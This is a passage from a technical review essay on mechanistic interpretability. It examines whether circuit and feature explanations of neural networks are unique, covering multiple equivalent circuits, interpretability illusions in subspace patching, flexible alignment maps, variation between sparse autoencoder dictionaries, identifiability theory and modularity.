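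The same may be true of many of the 45,543 readings of the first network. That would make the total less alarming, but even six incompatible readings of one circuit are too many for anyone who wants a unique explanation.

### Size, tasks and training

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The count of readings is too low because they skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading.

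By contrast, training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations as the gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected the number to fall because computing more gates leaves less spare capacity for alternative routes. Noisy training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

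*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also examines small networks trained on logical tasks, and finds that larger hidden layers produce significantly more equivalent circuits. Networks trained on simpler tasks ended up with a single causal pathway, but with more and more redundant circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as penalising large weights, were only weakly linked to uniqueness, so researchers can't count on getting a unique circuit by training a sparser network.

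These findings are hard to extrapolate to language models. Language models have vastly more parameters than the toy networks, which suggests that their behaviours have more explanations, but they also learn vastly more tasks, which suggests fewer.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* includes one experiment with more realistic data, in which the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They couldn't enumerate circuits in the whole network, so they extracted and searched its last few layers, which had ten neurons including the inputs and the output. These layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of them works with the rest of the network left intact, so the whole network has at least that many. The problem therefore isn't limited to artificial inputs, though the part they searched was still tiny.

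One counterexample in a toy network is enough to show that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but we can't infer from it how many explanations a language model's behaviour has. XOR is also unusually easy to explain in many ways, because apart from noise it has only four inputs, and an explanation has to get only those four cases right.

### Different circuits, similar performance

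In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their prompts contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The correct next word is the target word, so the model only has to copy. Four sets of prompts each used words from a different frequency band in the training data, from rare to common, and a fifth set mixed the bands.

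They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that checks each connection between components and removes it if replacing it barely changes the output. They ran it three times for each model and set of prompts, with new words each time, and obtained 75 circuits. The table gives the circuits' accuracy and the average overlap between them, which is the number of connections two circuits share as a percentage of all the connections in either.

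| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and one for common words share little more than a third of their connections. This does not show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways, because two circuits for the same frequency band overlap hardly more than that, and circuits do nearly as well on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the connections in a band's circuits appeared in all three runs.

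Redundancy explains how this can happen. As in the OR case, if two routes can each carry the information, ACDC can remove either one, and the other then becomes indispensable. Small differences between the prompts can determine which route survives, and therefore which whole circuit ACDC selects.

In the four larger models, however, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets of prompts were enough for nearly all of the circuits' performance. The connections that appeared in all five gave only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. These connections often involved previous-token heads and induction heads, which researchers already associate with copying. So the circuits seem to carry out similar algorithms even though their exact connections differ.

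The score also depends on the level of detail at which the circuit is tested. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the algorithm removed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the connections common to all five sets of prompts in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose from about 0.12 to 0.97. A reader who saw only the 0.97 would think the list of connections was nearly complete, but it leaves out most of what the circuit needs.

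To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different groups of components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. When a circuit for one rule was tested on the other, with two possible answers, it scored 0.58 on average.

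The evidence that the bands share a mechanism is therefore fairly strong but incomplete. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time. That figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in every model. By then, the activations may already have contained the answer, in which case the result shows only that the model stores the answer in the same form across bands. They also didn't test for differences at particular positions in the prompt, or for different features inside the same component.

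Circuits that describe the same mechanism can differ in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. Despite this overlap, the smaller circuits would be worse for predicting the model's answers on rare words.

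### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had used a standard analysis without correcting for the number of regions they tested, so some appeared significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It cites cases in which saliency maps, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

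In their own example, they ran 300 film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about films or language. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations (a probe) predicted this better than chance.

The comparison with the salmon is slightly unfair, because a random network still receives the words of the review and its activations can preserve information about them. A probe can therefore learn that a word like "terrible" predicts a bad review. The probe is using real information, but its success doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment of the review.

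Méloux and colleagues propose a simple check. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised versions of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that randomised versions of the model would rarely score as well. Researchers can randomise all the weights, or keep some parts of the original and scramble the rest, depending on what they want to rule out.

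They tried this on three kinds of probe, with 20 randomised networks each time:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of BERT beat random guessing easily, but none was significantly better than the randomised networks.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed.
- For the locations of places, the final layers of Pythia-160M passed, even though the randomised versions kept the original word embeddings.

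The test can therefore eliminate some findings without eliminating all of them. But 20 randomised networks is a very small sample. Even if none of them matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If just one does, p is 0.095, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The later layers of BERT showed a growing advantage in the sentiment test, so more randomised networks might have changed the conclusion.

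This test is also a very low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say. Passing it can show that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but not that the explanation is the only one. All 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network might pass, because a random network will seldom contain a circuit that computes XOR.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, think researchers should say openly what they have to assume to get from a good score to a causal claim. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." A patching experiment, for instance, measures exactly how the output changes. To conclude that the patched circuit is the mechanism behind a behaviour, researchers also have to assume that:

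- the circuit includes every route that matters;
- the patch doesn't activate routes that are normally dormant;
- the score captures the behaviour they want to explain.

A large patching effect doesn't test any of these assumptions.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. By their count, five used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so in part. They chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Some of the coding also looks too strict. Lin and Liu record no test that could have refuted the claims in Wang and colleagues' paper on the IOI circuit, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and reported a bad failure.

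In a second audit, two coders checked 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. Lin and Liu describe this finding as robust, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would have missed a section in the main text. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for a statement of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly about how well papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The audits therefore provide little evidence about how common the problem is.

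The proposal doesn't depend on the audits. Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it and list their assumptions. Authors should also test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it failed, or say what finding would count against it. Under the proposal, Wang and colleagues could have reported that their circuit supplies most of the behaviour and warned that other heads might take over if part of it were removed.

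Some researchers would reply that they are engineers and don't need to identify causes. Lin and Liu answer that such researchers can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. This seems right, but someone who claims only that an edit to a model works still assumes that future inputs will resemble the ones in the test.

### Explanations as tools

A more general version of the engineers' reply is that an explanation need only predict what a model will do and help people control it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* presents this as one possible response to its results, and Méloux and colleagues adopt a version of it. On this view, the 45,543 readings of the XOR network are a problem only if choosing the wrong one would lead to a bad prediction or a failed intervention.

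Classical mechanics presents a similar case. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient for a given problem, without first deciding which is the right description.

A statistical argument also supports the pragmatic position. Suppose an explanation is wrong on a share d of inputs. The probability that it passes n random tests is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is below 5% once d exceeds about 3/n. If an explanation chosen in advance passes 1,000 such tests, we can be fairly confident that it is wrong on less than 0.3% of inputs.

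Having many candidate explanations makes surprisingly little difference to prediction. If N explanations are each wrong on at least a fraction d of inputs, the probability that any of them passes all n tests is at most N(1 − d)ⁿ. With 45,543 candidates and 1,000 tests, this is below 5% when d is 1.4%. So although thousands of explanations might pass, all of them would probably be right on at least 98.6% of inputs, and a researcher who only wanted predictions could use any of them.

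Researchers can also control a model's behavior without finding a unique explanation for it. Marks and colleagues improved their profession classifiers by removing a set of features, and they did not need to show that it was the only set that would have worked.

This standard is strict because an explanation has to compete with simpler tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott noted that SAE features did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. For a pragmatist, that is a reason not to use them for this task, however well they describe the model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention several other practical tests of SAE features, including making a model forget specific knowledge and building more robust classifiers.

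### Choosing between rivals

Researchers sometimes publish incompatible explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and each produced an apparently valid account of how it worked, but the two accounts proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for ways to choose between explanations. Simplicity is an obvious criterion, but researchers could measure it by the number of parts in an explanation, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each measure might favour a different explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an otherwise equally good circuit.

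Another of their criteria is that an explanation should be hard to vary. They give it a score,

log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation

and call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. If both terms are in bits, an exception that takes 10 bits to describe has to improve the fit by more than 10 bits to be worth including. This penalises explanations that researchers have patched up to cover awkward cases. But two quite different explanations can both be hard to vary, since the score only has to be better than those of similar explanations.

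Fruitfulness is the most relevant of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria to the pragmatic position. It measures how well an explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was devised, including data that researchers seek out specifically to refute it. Rivals that fit the existing data equally well may differ in how well they predict new data.

### When rivals that agree in testing disagree in use

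The statistical argument for ignoring rival explanations depends on the inputs in use coming from the same distribution as the tests. If they don't, explanations that agreed on the tests can disagree on the new inputs. Marks and colleagues' classifiers are an example. Gender and profession always went together in the training data, so "the classifier detects gender" and "the classifier detects profession" would make the same prediction for every person in it. More biographies of the same kind wouldn't separate the two explanations. On the balanced test, they disagree in half the cases, and gender turned out to be the better explanation of the original classifiers.

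Even when the inputs don't change, tests can miss rare cases where two explanations disagree. If they disagree on 1 input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the difference. This may not matter to someone who wants good predictions on average, but it does to someone looking for rare failures.

Interventions can separate explanations that agree on every possible input. In an OR, where either of two routes is enough to produce the output, one researcher might attribute the output to the first route and another to the second. Both would predict the model's normal behaviour correctly, but removing only one route would not prevent the output, much as removing the name movers barely affected performance on the IOI task. Someone who used either explanation to control the model could therefore fail, even though its predictions were correct.

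Méloux and colleagues' formal framework makes the same point. They define an interpretability task by a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. Each explanation e then has an average error,

L(e) = E_q[D(true answer to q, answer given by e)]

where D is the measure of error and the average gives each question q a weight that reflects how much it matters. A task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. The same network can therefore have a unique explanation for one set of questions and thousands for another.

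For example, the two readings of the XOR circuit that disagree about neurons R and S do equally well on questions about the four ordinary inputs. If we also ask what happens when both neurons are off, running the network once with both forced off can distinguish them. That test is useful to someone who plans to edit those neurons, but not to someone who will only use the network normally.

For a language model, the hard part is finding a rival explanation, because a researcher who has one good explanation doesn't know which untested inputs or interventions would expose its weaknesses. Bayat Makou and colleagues' approach offers a practical way to find out, although it took about 736 GPU hours. Researchers can extract several circuits from different inputs, test each on the inputs used for the others, and look for cases where their predictions differ. This revealed the weakness of the common-word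 circuits in Pythia-1.4B, which a test on common words alone would have missed.

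## Whether the features found are the ones the network uses

Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits had different connections, but the program that runs a network defines what a connection is. Features have no such definition, so a researcher or a training procedure has to choose a direction, or some other function of the activations, before anyone can intervene on it. The intervention then shows what happens when that variable changes, but the network may never use the variable in normal operation.

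### Patching a direction

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

h_new = h + (v·h_source − v·h)·v

This replaces the part of the activation that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output in exactly the expected way even when the component normally has no effect on the task. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y:

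h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2·h₂ + h₃

The third unit alone determines the output. The first unit also holds x, but nothing downstream uses it, so it is disconnected. The second unit could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0.

Suppose the first two units form one component and the third is a route around it. A researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5:

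| Part patched | (h₁, h₂) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both units | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 5 |

Patching the diagonal makes the network behave as if the input were 5. The two runs differ along the diagonal only because the first unit differs, but a patch along the diagonal has to move both units equally. The patch therefore switches on the second unit, which adds 4 to the output. No input produces the resulting activation, (3, 2).

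Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction that records whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched the activations inside the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final position in the prompt, and tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the patch.

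| Part patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from everything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its part in that space, as in the toy network. (In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from every later component, so "disconnected" there means only that the three name movers' attention queries can't read it.)

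Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. If one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, any MLP between them will probably have a disconnected direction that varies with the signal and a dormant direction that could reproduce its effect. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the MLP learned anything about the task.

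The same mechanism may explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as earlier researchers had found. ROME makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with, say, "Rome". Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention stops working without its disconnected part. The edit can therefore succeed by creating a new path to the answer.

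### The reply, and what it left unsettled

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, accept that dormant routes can arise in this way but deny that they are illusions. They regard the routes as real facts about the geometry of a network's activations.

Their main argument applies the test for an illusion to the toy network's third unit, which carries the signal. They treat all three units as one layer, so the direction is (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing that leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

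This calculation has a flaw. The remainder has a length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. After rescaling, the output is 5 again and the correct direction passes. (Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it removes it.)

However, the diagonal direction now passes the test too. The output depends on the three units only through the combination 2·h₂ + h₃, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves that same combination. The diagonal direction can fail the test only if the third unit belongs to a different component from the first two.

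Makelov and colleagues concede that, after a suitable rotation of the three units, the diagonal acts as the correct direction, and the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They answer that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work in a real transformer, so researchers have good reason not to mix their activations. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption about which units matter that patching results alone can't establish.

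Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that a patch could halve the logit difference by lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, which hardly matters. This is true in general but misleading here, because the average logit difference is about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% therefore reduces typical odds from about 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. A component with that effect is worth explaining, especially since several components usually contribute to the same task.

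Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could pass such a test, since a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer.

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 represents the position of the names. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also found that the information was spread across attention heads. A direction in head 6 of layer 8, an S-inhibition head, had an IIA of 0% by itself, and IIA was still below 20% when they added head 10.

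Researchers still disagree about whether the MLP plays no part in the task or contains two sets of directions whose effects cancel in normal operation, so that the patch disturbs only one of them. Both accounts fit all the patches in the table. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first because near-perfect cancellation in so many MLPs would be surprising, and the result with random weights supports their view. They recommend patching the residual stream where possible, because no signal at that position can bypass it.

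### Alignment maps that can fit anything

DAS considers only rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, for swaps between real inputs, under five assumptions:

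- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own.
- The network solves the task.

The second adding network from the discussion of interchange interventions shows why this works. One unit holds x₁, the other holds x₂ + x₃, and the network outputs their sum. The wrong hypothesis was that the network first computes S = x₁ + x₂ and then adds x₃. On A = [1, 3, 5] the units hold (1, 8), and on B = [4, 5, 6] they hold (4, 11).

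An unrestricted map can assign new coordinates to these activations. It sends (1, 8) to (4, 5) and (4, 11) to (9, 6), which are the values of S and x₃ on A and B. Swapping S from B into A gives the coordinates (9, 5), for which the algorithm outputs 14. Neither A, B, nor C = [2, 1, 4] produces those coordinates, so the map can send them back to any unused activation. If that activation is (0, 14), the network also outputs 14.

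Filling in the other five swaps in the same way raises the IIA from 0.33 to 1.00, although the network never computes x₁ + x₂; the map computes it instead. The trick fails if we add the input [1, 5, 3], which produces the same activation as A but has a different value of S. This is why the theorem requires different inputs to have different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost always meet this condition before training, if we ignore rounding.

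A map this flexible could be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as maps. They first repeated the experiment in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. IIA again fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but it was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear ones, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the choice of map. Even on untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%.

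The hidden activations also showed signs of still encoding the first object's identity, which neither kind of map had isolated. This weakens the earlier inference that the network discards the identities after comparing the objects, since a search may fail only because the map is too simple.

They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, and fairly well with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

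These maps did fail one check, giving low IIA on test prompts with names that were absent from their training data. They had apparently learned what to do with particular names. But Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream kept its effect on new names, which is much better evidence that GPT-2 uses it.

### What a linear map assumes

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out most of this freedom, but it assumes that networks store the relevant variables in linear subspaces, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. A linear search can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies with strong evidence that some concepts are stored this way.

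Sutter and colleagues' results with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model give some support to linear maps. The model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. An eight-layer nonlinear map had a nearly perfect IIA from the beginning, so we can learn almost nothing from it about what training changed. But linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so linear maps may also contribute part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear hypothesis but can't justify this formally.

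Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about probes. A powerful probe can learn the property itself instead of reading it from the network, while a weak one may miss information that is present. They never agreed on how to choose a probe's power. Comparing with untrained networks also helps here, and testing a map on new names or sentences detects memorisation.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

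Researchers using an SAE don't have to propose variables in advance. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) divide this hope into three requirements. The list of features should be unique and complete, and each feature should be atomic, meaning that it can't be split into simpler ones.

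SAE "stitching" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. The test used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. Adding a feature that carries information the smaller SAE lacks should reduce the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the stitched version counts it twice. For example, if an activation contains "blue" at strength 3 and both SAEs have a feature for blue, the stitched reconstruction contains it at strength 6 and the error goes up.

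According to Lin and Liu's summary, about a third of the larger SAE's features are absent from the smaller one. The share depends on the similarity threshold used to classify a feature as new. Leask and colleagues counted a GPT-2 feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, but used a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma. Still, adding the new features improved reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

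The remaining features carried much the same information in a different form. Some were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller SAE. Others each resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them.

Sparse training encourages such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input shows one coloured shape. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. The nine-feature dictionary also gets a lower penalty if the penalty is the sum of the features' strengths. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, their strengths add up to 2, but a combined feature needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41.

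Two researchers who use these different dictionaries can both measure correctly and still find different numbers of causes. If the output depends only on whether the object is blue, the first dictionary gives one cause and the second gives three (blue circle, blue square and blue triangle). If the output requires the object to be both blue and square, the first dictionary gives an interaction between two features and the second gives a single cause.

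Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. This "meta-SAE" broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts often resembled features from smaller SAEs. The decomposition shows that a direction can be rewritten as a combination of more general ones, but not that the network uses those parts separately. A model that represents Einstein as a single concept might still give him a direction close to those of other scientists and other Germans. Only interventions on the parts could show whether later layers use them separately.

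Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with only the random starting values changed, shared only about 30% of their features. A feature that appears in several runs is therefore more credible than one that appears in a single run, though all the runs could make the same combinations if they use the same sparsity penalty.

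Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct list exists. They suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

### Information in pairs of features

An SAE treats an activation as a weighted sum of features, so it has no separate term for two features occurring together. Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that networks also encode how features combine. For instance, "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis".

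To test this, Claflin took an SAE with 50,000 features, trained on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and trained a second model to predict its reconstruction errors. The second model had a linear part and a part based on products of pairs of features, like the term x₁x₂ in the toy function. This reduced the error by about 23%, but the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction. Most of the gain therefore shows that a linear model could have done better than the original dictionary. Training all the parts together reduced the error by 41% compared with the SAE alone, again mainly through the linear part.

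Claflin also found that changing one of the learned pair-based features shifted the model's preference for certain words in a way that depended jointly on formality and emotion (p = 0.027). But Claflin had picked that feature from 7,500 because its activation differed most across the same kinds of text, and the experiment covers only one layer of one model. The evidence that networks store important information in pairs of features is therefore still weak.

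### When hidden variables can be recovered

Causal representation learning is the mathematical study of a similar problem. The assumption is that hidden variables z produce observed data x through an unknown function, x = g(z), and the question is when the data determine z. For a neural network, x would be the activations and z the features.

Passive observation is not enough to identify the real features without further assumptions. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Then so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Either pair could have produced the same data, so no amount of observational data can show which pair is the real one.

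Other distributions don't solve the problem if g can be any smooth function. We can stretch each variable until it is normally distributed, rotate the two as before and undo the stretching. This gives a different pair of independent variables with the original distributions, and a different g that produces exactly the same data.

If g is linear, though, non-normal distributions do help. For example, if two independent coin flips are each scored +1 or −1, their sum is zero exactly when their difference is not, so the sum and difference are dependent and can't be mistaken for the original flips. Independent component analysis, a classical method, uses this to recover the hidden variables, except for their order and scale. These usually don't matter, because renaming or rescaling a variable doesn't change what it means.

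Interventions can replace the assumption about distributions. If the observed data mix the normally distributed pair as x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, then x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so no direction stands out. Raising the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4 raises the variances of x₁ and x₂ to 2.5 and their covariance to 1.5. The data then have a variance of 4 along the direction (1, 1) and still 1 at right angles to it. The direction in which the variance changed is z₁, and the other is z₂.

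When hidden variables cause one another and g is linear, theorists have shown that one suitable intervention on each variable is enough to identify the variables, and that in the worst case all of these interventions are necessary. For nonlinear g, the known results rely on further conditions, such as two different interventions on each variable or limits on the form of g.

Sparsity can also make the active features identifiable. Suppose x is a sum of at most k features from a dictionary, and any 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent. Then x and the dictionary together determine which features are active. If two different sums of this kind gave the same x, subtracting one from the other would give a nontrivial combination of at most 2k directions equal to zero, which linear independence rules out.

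Recovering the dictionary itself, again except for order and scale, also requires data in which the features occur in enough different combinations and at varying strengths. In the example of coloured shapes, two colours never occur together and every feature has the same strength, so the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries can both describe the data perfectly.

A trained network meets some of these conditions better than others. Researchers can collect as many activations as they like, without measurement error. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions satisfy the independence condition for k up to 384, but a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and their sum does not satisfy it even for k = 2. Real features are also rarely statistically independent, because language is full of correlations. And when SAEs leave out part of the activation that the model needs, as in Marks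 and colleagues' experiments, an exact sparse sum does not describe the activation accurately.

It is harder to judge whether the interventions meet the theorems' assumptions. Researchers can set any activation to any value, which is more control than the theorems require, but the theorems also assume that each intervention changes only one hidden variable. Paired prompts come close to this when the variable is a property of the input. Changing "teacher" to "teachers" changes the subject's grammatical number and little else, so the resulting difference in activations is good evidence about how the network represents number. For an intermediate quantity that exists only inside the network, there may be no word to change. A researcher then has to guess the variable before intervening on it, although the intervention was supposed to identify it.

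## Whether networks are modular enough to be studied in parts

Researchers would have to guess less if a network consisted of modules they could study one at a time. But "modular" has two meanings in this literature, and a network can be modular in one sense but not the other.

In causal theory, a system is modular if one of its mechanisms can be changed without changing the others. Every neural network has this property because its program computes each activation with a separate equation. Self-repair doesn't violate modularity, since the later components still compute the same functions, but on different inputs.

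In the study of complex systems, modularity usually means what the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability in the 1960s. Parts interact strongly within a module and only weakly across modules. One of Simon's examples was a building in which heat passes easily between the cubicles in a room but slowly through the walls between rooms. We can ignore the other rooms when predicting how the temperatures in one room will even out over the next few minutes.

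### Why weak connections keep the error small

Suppose four variables form two modules, A and B. At every step, each variable takes a new value, which is a weighted sum of all four current values:

| Weights for the new value of | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B₁ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

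A researcher who studies module A alone treats its weights of 0.01 as zero. If all the values start between −1 and 1, they stay in that range, so the missing terms can change a variable in A by at most 0.02 in one step. At the next step, the module passes on at most 0.8 of the existing error, and the missing terms add up to 0.02 more. Whatever B does, the error can never exceed

0.02 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

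If all four variables start at 1, for example, the error peaks at 0.043.

The bound still holds if the system sets negative values to zero after each step, as many neural networks do, because this never increases the difference between two values. The bound then also limits interactions. With or without a change to A₁, the result is within 0.1 of the researcher's prediction from A alone, so the effect of the change is within 0.2 of its effect in isolation, whatever state B is in.

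The bound also depends on the connections inside the module. If the weights within A added up to 1.1 in each row instead of 0.8, and B's values still stayed between −1 and 1, the bound would be 0.32 after ten steps and 3.3 after thirty. In a deep network, even weak connections between modules could have large effects.

Nothing in the design of a standard transformer keeps these connections weak. If all 16 weights in the table were 0.2, a researcher could still change any one of them separately, but the bound for studying A alone would be 0.67. A transformer's residual stream similarly lets every component influence all later ones.

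### Clusters of neurons

Around 2020, researchers began to look for modules by treating a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as connection strengths. They searched for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. Trained networks often divided into such groups more cleanly than networks with the same weights randomly shuffled.

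But neurons were probably the wrong units. Sharkey and colleagues connect the early focus on them to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features may belong to several modules, but a clustering method usually assigns it to only one. So a network could look tangled at the level of neurons and still be nearly decomposable in other units.

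### Splitting the weights into simple parts

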